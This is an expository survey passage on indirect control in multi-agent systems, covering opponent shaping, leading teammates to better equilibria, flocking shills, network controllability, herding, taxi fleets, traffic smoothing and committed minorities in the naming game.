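If a shaper maximizes only its own reward, the result depends largely on whether the other agent is also a shaper. Training M-FOS against naive learners usually leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents against each other leads to reciprocity, according to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024). Lu and colleagues found that training M-FOS agents together from the start was unstable, so they began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. In Zhou and colleagues'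 round robin, M-FOS averaged −1.01 against itself, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines how extortion can turn into cooperation. The researchers used sequence models, which can adapt to what they see during an episode without changing their weights. Models trained against many fixed strategies learned to identify their opponent and play a best response within a 100-round game. This made them exploitable. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, through weight updates, from game to game.

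Both agents need to be able to adapt for this to work. Weis and colleagues trained agents against each other half the time and against random fixed strategies the other half, and the agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents at the start whom they were facing, the agents no longer had to learn about their opponents during play and ended up defecting.

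Lee and colleagues' controlled agent exploited naive learners and cooperated with copies of itself. They trained an update rule, DUOS, instead of a policy. DUOS changes the agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, after 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. When the researchers used DUOS's final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in just 14.1 per cent of rounds, so DUOS had obtained the learner's cooperation by changing its own policy over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end. This is weaker evidence than it seems that selfish shapers learn to cooperate, because Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of both copies' rewards whenever DUOS trained against itself.

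Shapers that have learned only to exploit can do badly against each other. In the tournament's game of Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against naive learners, didn't swerve. DUOS didn't swerve either, so they mostly crashed when they played against it. SHAPER and M-FOS got the two lowest scores of all when each played against copies of itself. Lee and colleagues made DUOS harder to exploit by repeatedly training new opponents to beat it and adding them to its training. This reduced the most an opponent could gain against it in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144 per round.

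## Leading a team to one of several equilibria

When every agent receives the same payoff, a controlled agent cannot gain at the others' expense, but the team can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium that no agent can move it out of without a temporary loss. A controlled agent that accepts this loss may be able to lead the others to a better equilibrium.

### A teammate that responds to recent play

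*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies this problem in *ad hoc teams*, whose members cooperate without having planned together. In one example, a firm depends on an old trading program it cannot easily modify and adds a new program to work alongside the old one. The new program, the leader, knows how its teammate chooses actions but can influence it only through its own actions. Both agents receive the payoff shown in the table.

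| | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 | Teammate plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 1** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Leader plays 2** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Leader plays 3** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Without randomisation, the game has two equilibria. Both agents play 1, or both play 3, which is better. They have been playing 1, perhaps because the teammate doesn't trust the leader to play 3. The teammate expects the leader to repeat its last action and plays the best response, which in this game is to copy that action.

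The leader can jump straight to 3 or go through 2:

| Round | Jump: leader, teammate | Payoff | Steps: leader, teammate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 25 | 1, 1 | 25 |
| **2** | 3, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 10 |
| **3** | 3, 3 | 40 | 3, 2 | 33 |
| **4** | 3, 3 | 40 | 3, 3 | 40 |

Stone and colleagues judge a route by adding up how far each round's payoff falls short of 40. The total is 15 + 40 = 55 for the jump and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the steps, so the slower route is better. By round 4, the team has earned more on either route than it would have by staying at 25.

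The cost can rise if the teammate remembers more rounds. Suppose it best-responds to the mix of actions the leader played in the last three rounds. After the leader has played 3 once, the teammate expects 16.7 from playing 1 and 13.3 from playing 3, so it stays at 1. The leader therefore gets a payoff of 0 twice, and the jump costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual route, the leader plays 2 twice while the teammate is still playing 1, and then 3 three times while the teammate plays 2. This costs 15 + 60 + 21 = 96 (the paper prints 106, apparently an arithmetic error), so jumping now has a slightly lower cost.

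The loss from jumping doesn't grow with every extra round of memory, because the teammate switches once the leader has played 3 in more than 5/13 of the rounds the teammate remembers. The jump takes one round with a payoff of 0 if the teammate remembers two rounds, two if it remembers three to five, and four if it remembers ten. With a memory of ten, the total loss is 175. The agents share the payoff, so the teammate bears this loss too, and the game must last long enough for the leader to recover it.

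With a one-round memory, the best route to the target never takes more rounds than the number of actions available to the agent with fewer actions, because a route that returned to an earlier action could skip everything in between. A computer can therefore find the best route quickly, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the memory. In 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop, Stone and colleagues could solve games with 60 actions per agent if the teammate remembered one round, but only games with four actions per agent if it remembered five rounds.

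They also generated 1,000 random games of each size to see how often leading gradually is better than jumping. With three actions per agent and a one-round memory, the gradual route was better from at least one starting point in only 44 games. With ten actions, it was better in 928.

### When there are several followers

In a two-agent team, the leader can always reach the best joint action by playing its own part and waiting for the teammate to respond. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that this can fail with two followers, B and C. All three agents receive the same payoffs, shown below.

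| | Leader plays 1 | Leader plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **B and C both play 1** | 5 | 8 |
| **Only B plays 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Only C plays 2** | 2 | 6 |
| **B and C both play 2** | 4 | 20 |

All three agents start by playing 1, and each follower best-responds to what the other two just did. If the leader switches to 2, B would get 8 by staying at 1 or 4 by switching alone, and C would get 8 by staying or 6 by switching alone. Both stay, so the team never reaches 20, and the leader can do no better than play 2 for a payoff of 8. If the interested party also controlled B, it could move both the leader and B to 2, and C would follow because it would then get 20 instead of 4.

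The leader can succeed if one follower has a reason to switch first. In another of Agmon and Stone's games, C can raise the payoff from 5 to 10 by switching while the other two play 1. The leader switches in the same round, which brings the payoff to 14. B then switches because that raises the payoff to 20.

Agmon and Stone find the best plan by drawing a graph with a point for every joint action and an arrow for every move the leader can bring about. If the leader cannot reach the best joint action, it looks for the cycle of joint actions with the highest average payoff and takes the route there that loses the least payoff. The computing time is polynomial in the number of joint actions, but that number doubles with each added agent that has two actions.

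Longer memories can make the best joint action reachable. In one example, followers B and C should both play 2, but they keep choosing different actions. When B is playing 1 and C is playing 2, each switches to the action the other has just taken, so they still don't match. If they remember two rounds, each sees that the other has played both actions equally often. Action 2 then has the higher average payoff for both, so they both choose it. Agmon and Stone also give a game in which a longer memory makes the best joint action unreachable.

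Adding leaders doesn't always help either. If at least two team members are best-responders, then in some games the team cannot reach its best joint action from where it starts.

The leader may also misjudge its teammate, which could be another leader. Agmon and Stone consider a two-agent game in which the teammate is equally likely to be a best-responder, a leader that thinks the controlled agent is a best-responder, or a leader that recognises it as a fellow leader. Treating the teammate as a best-responder has the lowest expected cost, 14, compared with about 19 and 15 for the other two assumptions. A correct assumption would give a cost between 0 and 12, depending on the teammate's type.

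### Influence diagrams and relevance graphs

The leader in Stone and colleagues' work needs to know its teammate's rule for choosing actions. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether guiding one agent is enough to coordinate a team whose agents are still learning. Their example is two logistics companies that share a warehouse, where each company's robots can save space or work fast.

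| | B saves space | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A works fast** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff. The companies are in equilibrium if both save space or both work fast. B prefers to save space only if it thinks A is more than 40 per cent likely to do so.

A *multi-agent influence diagram* shows who decides what, what each agent knows and what its payoff depends on. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision starts at something the agent observes before choosing, and an arrow into a payoff starts at something the payoff depends on. In the logistics game, each company's decision has arrows to both payoffs. No arrow connects the two decisions because the companies choose at the same time.

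The *relevance graph* keeps only the decisions. It has an arrow from A's decision to B's if B needs to know how A chooses before it can work out its own best choice. The formal test adds an imaginary input that affects how A chooses. A's rule for choosing is relevant if B could still learn something about its own payoff from this input, given its own action and everything it observes.

When the companies choose simultaneously, each needs to know the other's rule, so the arrows form a cycle. If B could see A's choice first, B would not need to know A's rule. B would save space if A did and work fast if A did. A could then predict B's response and choose between 9 and 5. The graph would have only one arrow, from B's decision to A's, so the game could be solved one decision at a time, starting with B's.

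Liu and colleagues argue that cycles cause trouble for agents that learn independently, because each is trying to respond to others that keep changing. One common remedy is to train the agents together, then let them act separately. Another is to remove the cycle by guiding the agents.

In the diagram of unguided agents, the other agent's decision affects the targeted agent's payoff through a signal, a pattern of behaviour that the other agent must produce on its own. Under *targeted intervention*, the targeted agent receives the signal from outside. The other agent still responds to what the targeted agent does, but the targeted agent no longer needs the other agent's rule to work out its own choice, so the graph has no cycle.

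However, guidance doesn't remove the cycle if the targeted agent's payoff still depends directly on what the other agent does. In the logistics game, A gets 9 or 3 for saving space, depending on B's choice. Telling A to save space adds an input to its decision, but the two arrows in the relevance graph remain. With a bonus of more than 2 for saving space, A would do better to save space whatever B did, so A could ignore B's choice. The graph wouldn't show this, because it records which payoffs depend on which decisions but not how strongly. Whether the graph has a cycle therefore depends on how the modeller draws the targeted agent's payoff.

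### The pre-strategy intervention

Liu and colleagues guide the targeted agent by adding a *pre-decision* that feeds into its ordinary decision. A learned rule, the *pre-policy*, combines what the agent observes with a guidance signal, and its output influences the agent's choice. They call this a *pre-strategy intervention*. The objective is

U_tot = U_task + U_sec

where U_task is the payoff from the team's task and U_sec is the payoff from a secondary goal, such as following a particular convention. The secondary goal must not conflict with the task. It serves to pick out one equilibrium from several that are equally good for the task.

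They measure the effect of an intervention as

P(U_tot = u* with the intervention) − P(U_tot = u* without it)

where u* is the value at the preferred equilibrium, and each probability is an average over the equilibria the agents might reach. If the agents reached the preferred equilibrium half the time on their own and 90 per cent of the time with guidance, the effect would be 0.4. (Other causal measures appear in "Measuring influence, and how it differs from control".)

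They prove, under mild mathematical conditions, that some intervention maximises this effect and that some intervention does not reduce the probability of u*. The second claim is trivial, as they acknowledge in their proof, because doing nothing doesn't reduce that probability. Neither result guarantees that the best intervention has any positive effect, so whether guiding one agent helps has to be tested experimentally.

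In the experiments, the pre-policy is a small neural network. It receives the targeted agent's observations and its latest score on the secondary goal, and passes its output to the part of the agent that evaluates actions. The agent and the pre-policy train together on the task reward plus a weighted bonus for the secondary goal.

### Navigation and Hanabi

The first test uses the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a simple two-dimensional simulation. Three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The targeted agent gets a bonus for staying close to a particular landmark, which makes its movements easier for the others to predict. Training lasts two million time steps.

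The other test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must play the cards of each colour in order, from 1 to 5, and can give only a limited number of hints. Each colour has only one 5, so discarding it lowers the highest possible score. The main experiment has two players. When the targeted agent's partner holds one or more 5s that nobody has hinted at, the agent loses a point on the secondary goal if it gives a hint that doesn't point to one of them. Training lasts a billion time steps.

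Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. They report the scores as plotted curves with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and describe the main results as follows:

| Compared with | Task score | Secondary goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The same learning algorithm without guidance** | Higher | Higher |
| **The bonus without the pre-policy** | Higher | Similar |
| **The intervention applied to every agent** | Similar | Higher |
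| **LIIR and LAIES** | Higher | Not compared |

LIIR and LAIES are earlier methods that give every agent an extra reward. The researchers left out one of LAIES's two components because that component uses the agents' joint actions during training, so they didn't test the full method.

The results for independent learning fit the argument about cycles. In the navigation task, independent Q-learners with one guided agent did about as well as VDN, a method that trains the agents' value estimates jointly. In Hanabi, independent learners with guidance matched or beat jointly trained ones. But these results don't show that removing a cycle caused the improvement. A targeted agent that always heads for the same landmark is more predictable, which could make learning easier for its teammates whether or not the graph has a cycle.

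The guided teams did clearly better than teams in which each agent had its own network, but often only about as well as unguided teams whose agents shared one network. A designer who controls the whole team might therefore get the same task score by having the agents share a network, which someone who controls only one agent can't do.

The guided team kept its advantage in four-player Hanabi, where it scored significantly higher than both the unguided team and the team in which every agent received guidance. But when the researchers added noise to the agents' beliefs about the cards only during testing, the guided team scored about the same as the unguided team with a shared network and had no significant advantage on the secondary goal.

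The researchers overestimate how strongly the high secondary scores in Hanabi show that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium. These scores measure whether the targeted agent follows a rule it is rewarded for following, and don't show that its partner has learned to interpret the hints. The higher task scores are better evidence of an effect on the partner, but to establish an equilibrium, the researchers would also have to check that neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone.

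The choice of which agent to guide may also matter. In a version of the navigation task with one agent five times as fast as the other two, guiding a slower agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents. They chose the agent to guide by hand in all their experiments and leave a general rule to future work.

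### Is this indirect control?

The bonus is compatible with indirect control if the interested party owns the targeted agent, because an owner can train its agent on any reward. In the logistics example, however, A is a separate company, so paying it to save space would be a direct incentive, and only A's effect on B would be indirect.

It is less clear whether the other agents' rewards stayed the same in the experiments. Liu and colleagues state that only the targeted agent receives the bonus, but they also include it in the team reward and say that this combined reward guides the learning of the entire system. If a method such as VDN trains every agent on the team reward, the bonus may affect the other agents' learning directly. The experiments with independent learners are therefore a better test of whether the targeted agent alone can influence the others.

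Even in that test, the other agents are easy to lead because they are still learning and they share the task reward.

A partner that has stopped learning can still follow a leader if its fixed policy responds to the leader's actions, as the teammate's does in Stone and colleagues' work. For example, a navigation partner that avoids occupied landmarks would adjust to a predictable leader, but one that always goes to the same landmark would not. Conventions are harder to introduce to partners with fixed policies. If a Hanabi partner's policy doesn't treat a hint about a 5 as a reason to keep the card, giving hints more consistently won't change that.

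A partner that is still learning may already have an established way of playing. The leader in Liu and colleagues' experiments didn't have to overcome one, because the agents learned together from the start. Suppose A and B have both worked fast for 100 rounds, and B best-responds to the average of everything A has done. A would have to save space for 67 rounds before B switched, earning 3 per round instead of 5, a total loss of 134. After that, A would earn 4 more per round than when both worked fast, so it would need another 34 rounds to come out ahead.

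The outcome the leader wants must be worth choosing for a self-interested partner, even if the partner doesn't share the leader's goal. In the logistics game, B saves space when A does because it then gets 9 instead of 6. If B got only 5 when both saved space, it would work fast instead. A leader that kept saving space would then earn 3, less than the 5 it could get by working fast too. The interested party would need a threat or some other way to make B's payoff depend on B's choice, as in "Threats and binding commitments".

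Human partners may also change how they respond to a leader, as drivers did with the autonomous car in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments. Those drivers had a reason to resist because they wanted to get ahead of the car, and teammates with a shared goal would not have that reason. But if teammates learned to anticipate the leader's moves, a leader that relied on a fixed model of them could still choose the wrong route.

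## Moving flocks, crowds and conventions with a few controlled agents

The teammates in the last section followed a leader because they shared its payoff. Birds in a flock, drivers in a queue and people who use the same word often just match their neighbours' direction, keep their distance or repeat what they last heard. Models of such groups give each agent a *local rule*, which depends only on the agents around it, and usually leave payoffs out. Indirect control leaves these rules unchanged. A controlled agent can still affect agents it never meets, because uncontrolled agents pass on what they pick up. The interested party has to work out how many agents to control and where to put them.

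### Turning a flock with one shill

In *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, Han, Li and Guo (2010) use *soft control* to mean changing a group's behaviour without changing the local rules of its existing members or broadcasting orders to them. Their example is a flocking model Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. In this model, birds fly across a plane at the same speed, and at each step every bird turns to the average heading of all the birds within a fixed distance, including itself. This average is the direction of the sum of their velocities, so a bird flying at 0° whose only neighbour flies at 90° turns to 45°.

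Han and colleagues add one bird that they control. They call it a *shill*, a word for a seller's accomplice who poses as a customer, because the other birds treat it as an ordinary neighbour and give it no extra weight. All the birds start with headings between 0° and 180°, and the shill has to turn them all to 180°. At each step, its control law does the following:

1. Find the bird whose heading is furthest from 180°.
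2. Put the shill at that bird's position.
3. Give the shill a heading that is ahead of that bird's by a fixed angle β, or 180° if the bird is already within β of the target.

The shill can't always fly at 180°. If the worst bird and all its neighbours fly at 0°, adding one opposite velocity shortens the sum of their velocities but doesn't turn it. A shill at 90° does turn the sum, but with 50 birds flying at 0° around it, it turns them by only arctan(1/50), or about 1.15°.

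The proof that this works tracks the gap between the worst bird's heading and 180°. The gap can never grow, because every new heading is an average of headings that lie between the worst one and the target, so it either goes to zero or levels off at a positive value. When the shill turns the worst bird, that bird's neighbours may pull it back on later steps, but averaging always preserves some of the turn. For as many steps as there are birds, its heading therefore stays at least some small angle δ closer to 180° than the old worst heading. Meanwhile, the shill moves on to whichever bird is now worst. Once it has had time to turn every bird, they are all at least δ closer to 180° than the old worst heading, so the gap has shrunk by at least δ. The gap can't level off at a positive value, because it would then have to keep shrinking by a fixed amount, so it goes to zero.

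This argument proves that the flock will turn but gives almost no information about when. Each step in which birds are pulled back can divide the guaranteed gain by roughly the number of birds, so for 50 birds δ is less than 10⁻⁸³ degrees. The flock actually does much better than this worst case, and in Han and colleagues' simulation a shill with β at 90° brought 50 birds into alignment.

Unlike any physical bird, the shill also knows every bird's position and heading, jumps across the flock in a single step, and displays a heading different from the direction it moves. Han and colleagues suggest that a robot bird might one day lead flocks away from airports, but note that nobody has shown that real birds follow this model.

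### Leaders that never turn

A simpler approach is to add several *fixed-heading leaders*, which fly in the desired direction regardless of the other birds and so need no information about them. If the flock is large and dense enough, a sufficient proportion of leaders will almost surely align it. But in open space, a bird that leaves a leader's neighbourhood may never meet a leader again.

*Nondestructive Intervention to Multi-Agent Systems through an Intelligent Agent* (Han and Wang, 2013) compares these leaders with a more realistic shill that has to fly from one bird to the next. Flying back through the flock could do harm, because nearby birds would copy the shill's wrong heading. The shill therefore keeps to the target heading whenever it has neighbours and turns only when alone. In the simplest version, it flies forward through the flock, makes a wide U-turn outside it, comes back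 in from behind and repeats. In a better version, the shill looks for gaps inside the flock through which it can turn back sooner.

This shill must fly faster than the flock, but Han and Wang prove that a limited speed is enough. If the shill regularly influences every bird, directly or through others, the headings converge exponentially and all the birds stay within a moving circle of fixed radius. The shill therefore doesn't have to keep accelerating to catch birds that drift apart.

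Each setting had 500 simulation runs. Without noise, the single shill always aligned the flock. One flock split into several groups without the shill but reached the desired heading after 1,999 steps with it. Fixed-heading leaders did better as their number grew, but they left sparse flocks poorly aligned.

When Han and Wang added a small random error to every bird's heading, feedback had a clearer advantage. The leaders gradually lost the birds around them, while the shill went after those that strayed and kept the flock well aligned. With large errors, neither method helped, because the birds scattered too widely for the shill to visit them all.

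The leaders' weakness depends on the open space. *How does the interaction radius affect the performance of intervention* studies a flock in a square whose opposite edges join, so a bird that leaves on one side returns on the other. A shill eventually turns the whole flock to its own heading, even if the flock had already agreed on a different one, because the shill never changes course. The distance at which birds notice each other affects only how long this takes. If the shill instead follows the averaging rule like the other birds, the flock's final heading is, on average, somewhere between its old heading and the shill's starting one.

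### One leader in a network

*Guiding swarm behavior by soft control* applies shills to two other models: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one in which people average one another's opinions. In averaging models, a fixed network often determines who influences whom. If the network is connected, a leader that holds its own value constant eventually brings everybody to that value. Bringing different agents to different values is harder.

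Zhao, Guan and Wang (2016), in *Non-Fragility and Partial Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem. Each agent i has a value xᵢ, which moves towards its neighbours' values:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j. The leader's equation has an extra term u, which the interested party chooses. As with learners, the system is controllable if some choice of u can take it from any state to any other.

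Suppose three agents stand in a line, with links of strength 1. If the leader is at one end, its value x₁ affects the near follower, whose value x₂ affects the far follower:

dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₂)

dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃

The leader can set both followers' values because the far one responds later. For example, if both start at 0, the leader can raise its own value, which pulls up the near follower and then the far one. If the leader then lowers its value sharply, the near follower returns to 0 while the far one is still above 0.

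If the leader is in the middle, each follower responds only to the leader:

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

dx₃/dt = x₁ − x₃

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the leader's value and leaves the difference between the followers, which shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. A difference of 10 falls to 3.7 after one unit of time and 0.5 after three, whatever the leader does. The leader can move the followers as a pair but cannot separate them, even though it is closer to both of them than a leader at the end would be.

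### The rank test

Zhao and colleagues' test finds such obstacles without solving the equations. The matrix L, called the *Laplacian*, collects the links so that the whole system becomes dx/dt = −Lx + bu. The vector b has a 1 for the leader and a 0 for everyone else. The test uses a matrix with the columns b, −Lb, L²b and so on, one column per agent. These columns describe the input's direct effect, its effect through one link, its effect through two links, and so on. The system is controllable if and only if the rank of the matrix equals the number of agents. For the two lines, the rows are:

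| Agent | Leader at the end | Leader in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 1, −1, 2 | 1, −2, 6 |
| **One follower** | 0, 1, −3 | 0, 1, −3 |
| **Other follower** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, −3 |

The rank is 3 when the leader is at the end. When the leader is in the middle, both followers have the same row, so the rank is 2.

The rows also determine which agents the leader can still control when the whole system fails the test. Zhao and colleagues call a group of agents *partially controllable* if the leader can bring all of them to any chosen values, whatever happens to the rest. They prove that a group is partially controllable if and only if its rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A leader in the middle of the line can therefore control its own value and that of either follower, but not all three at once. This may be enough for an interested party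 that cares about only a few agents. A single follower is always controllable if some path in the network connects it to the leader.

The failure in the middle occurs only when the two links are exactly equally strong. If one link is stronger, the follower on that link responds faster and the leader can separate the two followers. Zhao and colleagues show that almost every choice of link strengths makes a connected network controllable. However, if the strengths were 1 and 1.01, the followers would respond almost identically, and the leader would have to make very large movements to separate them quickly.

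Passing the test doesn't mean that the leader can keep the agents at their targets. In the line with the leader at the end, the far follower stays still only if its value equals the near follower's. The leader can bring them to 0 and 1 at a chosen moment, but they immediately start moving again. Maintaining the difference requires something else, such as a second leader with a different value.

The leader's placement affects how well control survives the loss of agents. A line with its leader at the end is controllable whatever the link strengths, but losing any agent between the two ends cuts off every agent beyond it. Zhao and colleagues prove that a network can remain controllable after losing any set of followers only if the leader has a direct link to every follower. The links must also have suitable strengths, which means that no two of the leader's links can be equally strong. More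 generally, with suitable strengths, a network stays controllable after losing any k followers if no such loss would split it.

### Crowds too large to follow one by one

In a large crowd, the number of controlled agents needed depends on how many people each of them can reach. *Impact of the controlled agents on the dynamics of the Kirman model*, a text from a 2013 student internship, shows this with a model of herding. Each agent is in one of two states. It sometimes switches on its own and sometimes copies an agent in the other state. The text adds M controlled agents that never leave the desired state. If every ordinary agent can copy every other agent, the average share of ordinary agents in the desired state is

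(ε₁ + M) / (ε₁ + ε₂ + M)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the rates of spontaneous switching into and out of that state, relative to the rate of copying one particular agent. If both are 1, half the agents are in the desired state without any control, and 90 per cent are with eight controlled agents. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the same eight would be enough for a hundred people or a million.

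This result assumes that everyone sees the controlled agents, as they might see celebrities. If each person has only a limited number of contacts, M in the formula becomes M/N, where N is the number of ordinary agents. Eight controlled agents among 1,000 ordinary ones then raise the share only from 50 to 50.2 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take 8,000 controlled agents.

Many models of leaders in large crowds make the celebrity assumption, which is that a leader's effect on each follower doesn't weaken as the crowd grows. *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* (Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and keeps the number of leaders fixed while the number of followers goes to infinity. The followers are interchangeable, so the leader can plan using their overall distribution instead of tracking each one, an approach called a *mean-field* model.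 The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the leader's best plan for a finite crowd approaches the best plan for an infinite one as the crowd grows. This makes the calculation manageable, but the model assumes the leader's influence, so it doesn't show that a leader the crowd doesn't notice would have any.

A leader that moves also has to avoid losing its followers. Albi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-Macro and Macro-Macro Limits for Controlled Leader-Follower Systems*, give each leader the control

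u = −α (x − centre of the followers) − (1 − α) (x − destination)

where x is the leader's position and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, the crowd is centred at 0 and the destination is 100 metres away. The control then pulls the leader towards the 50-metre mark, and this point moves forward as the crowd catches up. With α at 0, the leader would make straight for the destination and might leave the crowd behind. With α at 1, it would stay with the crowd and lead it nowhere. This rule comes from minimising the cost over a very short time ahead, because finding the best plan for the whole journey is too demanding for large groups.

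### Pushing and herding

Some controlled agents move others by repelling them, as a sheepdog does. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) reviews his group's work, in which leaders repel followers that also wander at random. The controller plans with densities, which describe how many agents are at each place, then converts the plan into a velocity for each leader.

A short calculation shows why a tighter formation takes more leaders. Let ρ be the followers' density, v the velocity that the leaders' repulsion gives them, and D the strength of their random movement. The formation holds when the flow due to repulsion cancels the spreading due to noise:

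ρv = D dρ/dx

The required push is therefore D times the slope of the logarithm of the density. For the density to double every metre, v must be about 0.69D. If the followers wander twice as strongly, the leaders must push twice as hard. Di Bernardo's group derived conditions of this kind for the minimum quantity of leaders. They also found that, under disturbances, leaders that adjust their formation to the followers' errors can leave up to 90 per cent less error than leaders that follow a fixed plan.

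In *shepherding*, a few herders must drive many targets to a goal region. In the group's model, each herder picks a target within its sensing range, favouring those furthest from the goal, and moves behind it to push it inwards. This resembles the flocking shill's strategy of going to the worst bird. The number of herders needed grows as a power of the number of targets, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were one half, a hundred times as many targets would need only ten times as many herders. Herders influence only nearby targets, but unlike the controlled agents in the herding model, they can finish with one target and move to another.

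Herding also works less well when the density of targets falls below a critical level. Di Bernardo attributes this to *percolation*, the point at which separate links join into one large network. When targets are sparse, a herder that can sense only nearby ones is presumably less able to find its way from one to the next.

### Choosing how many agents to control

An interested party that pays for each controlled agent may not want as many as possible. To choose the number, Park and colleagues have to find out how the controlled agents should behave, and how the others would respond, for every possible number. Retraining all the agents for each number would take too long, so the researchers train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that produces the weights of other networks. Given a number of controlled agents, it produces strategies for them and for the other agents.

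Their taxi simulation covers the area from Manhattan to LaGuardia Airport between 4 and 8 p.m., using trip data from May 2014. Uncontrolled drivers maximise their fares. Controlled drivers get the same synthetic fare for every trip, minus a charge for going to areas with too many taxis, so they have no reason to prefer expensive trips. The designer's score gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of requests served and 0.4 to the share of fares left after paying the controlled drivers.

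With 100 drivers and none controlled, the score was 0.471. The best design raised it by 0.70 to 13.89 per cent, depending on the cost of hiring. At $4 an hour, the designer did best by controlling 55 drivers, which raised the score by 7.29 per cent. One shill can turn a whole flock, but the taxi drivers don't imitate their neighbours, so a controlled driver can affect the others only by changing where it is worthwhile for them to go.

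The finding that control helps only within certain ranges of fleet size rests on these changes:

| Total drivers | Change in requests served | Change in fares |
|---|---|---|
| **60** | +5.29% | −3.20% |
| **100** | +16.37% | +1.53% |
| **200** | None noticeable | None noticeable |

Park and colleagues explain that when there are few drivers, there is enough demand for all of them wherever they go. When there are many, even selfish drivers cover most of the city. Controlled drivers help most when the number of drivers is in between, because selfish drivers then crowd into profitable areas and leave passengers elsewhere waiting. With 100 drivers, requests served rose much more than total fares, so the average fare per trip fell by about 13 per cent. Most of the gain therefore went to passengers whose trips were worth less to drivers.

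These results come from simulated drivers, and real drivers might behave differently. The researchers checked that a single simulated driver could gain almost nothing by learning a different strategy, which supports the claim that the simulated drivers were near equilibrium.

### Smoothing traffic with automated cars

Road traffic is a physical test of control through local rules. When a driver brakes a little too hard, the driver behind often brakes harder still, and this can grow into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic. An automated car can interrupt the wave by holding a steady speed and leaving a gap in front. When the cars ahead slow down, it lets the gap shrink instead of braking sharply, so the driver behind has less to react to.

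Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one controlled car could smooth the flow of more than 20 cars on a circular track. When humans drove every car, stop-and-go waves formed even though the track had no junctions or bottlenecks. Controlling the speed of a single car, less than 5 per cent of the traffic, damped the waves and cut total fuel consumption by up to about 40 per cent. A single-lane ring is a favourable setting, however, because nobody can overtake the controlled car or pull into the gap in front of it, and its effect on the cars behind eventually reaches the cars ahead.

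In November 2022, researchers put 100 controlled cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), an account by members of the team, describes a trend towards energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. The team measured the surrounding traffic with roadside cameras and cautioned that precise figures are hard to get this way. This result is weaker evidence than the ring experiment, because traffic varies from day to day and the researchers couldn't repeat the same rush hour without the controlled cars.

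### Committed minorities in the naming game

A convention, such as the name for a thing, is harder to change than a flock's heading because each person has a reason to keep using the same word as everyone else. The controlled agents form a *committed minority*, a group that always uses the new word. Many models predict a *tipping point*, the minimum size at which such a minority can overturn the convention.

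Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, find a tipping point in a version of the *naming game* with two opinions, A and B. Each uncommitted agent holds A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. Two conversations with an agent committed to A are therefore enough to convert an agent from B to A, if nobody voices B to it in between.

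Everyone starts with B except for a fraction p of the population, which is committed to A. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the fraction that holds only B changes at the rate

−n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B

where n_A, n_B and n_AB are the fractions of uncommitted agents that hold A, B and both. The last term represents B holders who add A after hearing it from a committed agent. The third represents agents with both opinions who go back to B after talking to B holders. While p is small, the return flow keeps pace and most of the population stays with B. When p reaches about 9.8 per cent, the flow back to B can no longer keep up, and the fraction holding only B drops abruptly from 65 per cent to zero.

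In a finite population, a minority below the threshold would also win eventually, since its members never switch and chance will at some point favour them. But the expected time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population size, so doubling the population adds a roughly constant amount. In a large population, the change is therefore quick above the threshold and too slow to matter in practice below it.

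The threshold depends on what the other agents believe and on whether a rival minority is also committed. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority is enough when the uncommitted agents hold a wider variety of opinions. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* finds that if the share of agents committed to opinion B is above a critical value, adding agents committed to opinion A brings only gradual gains and never tips the population.

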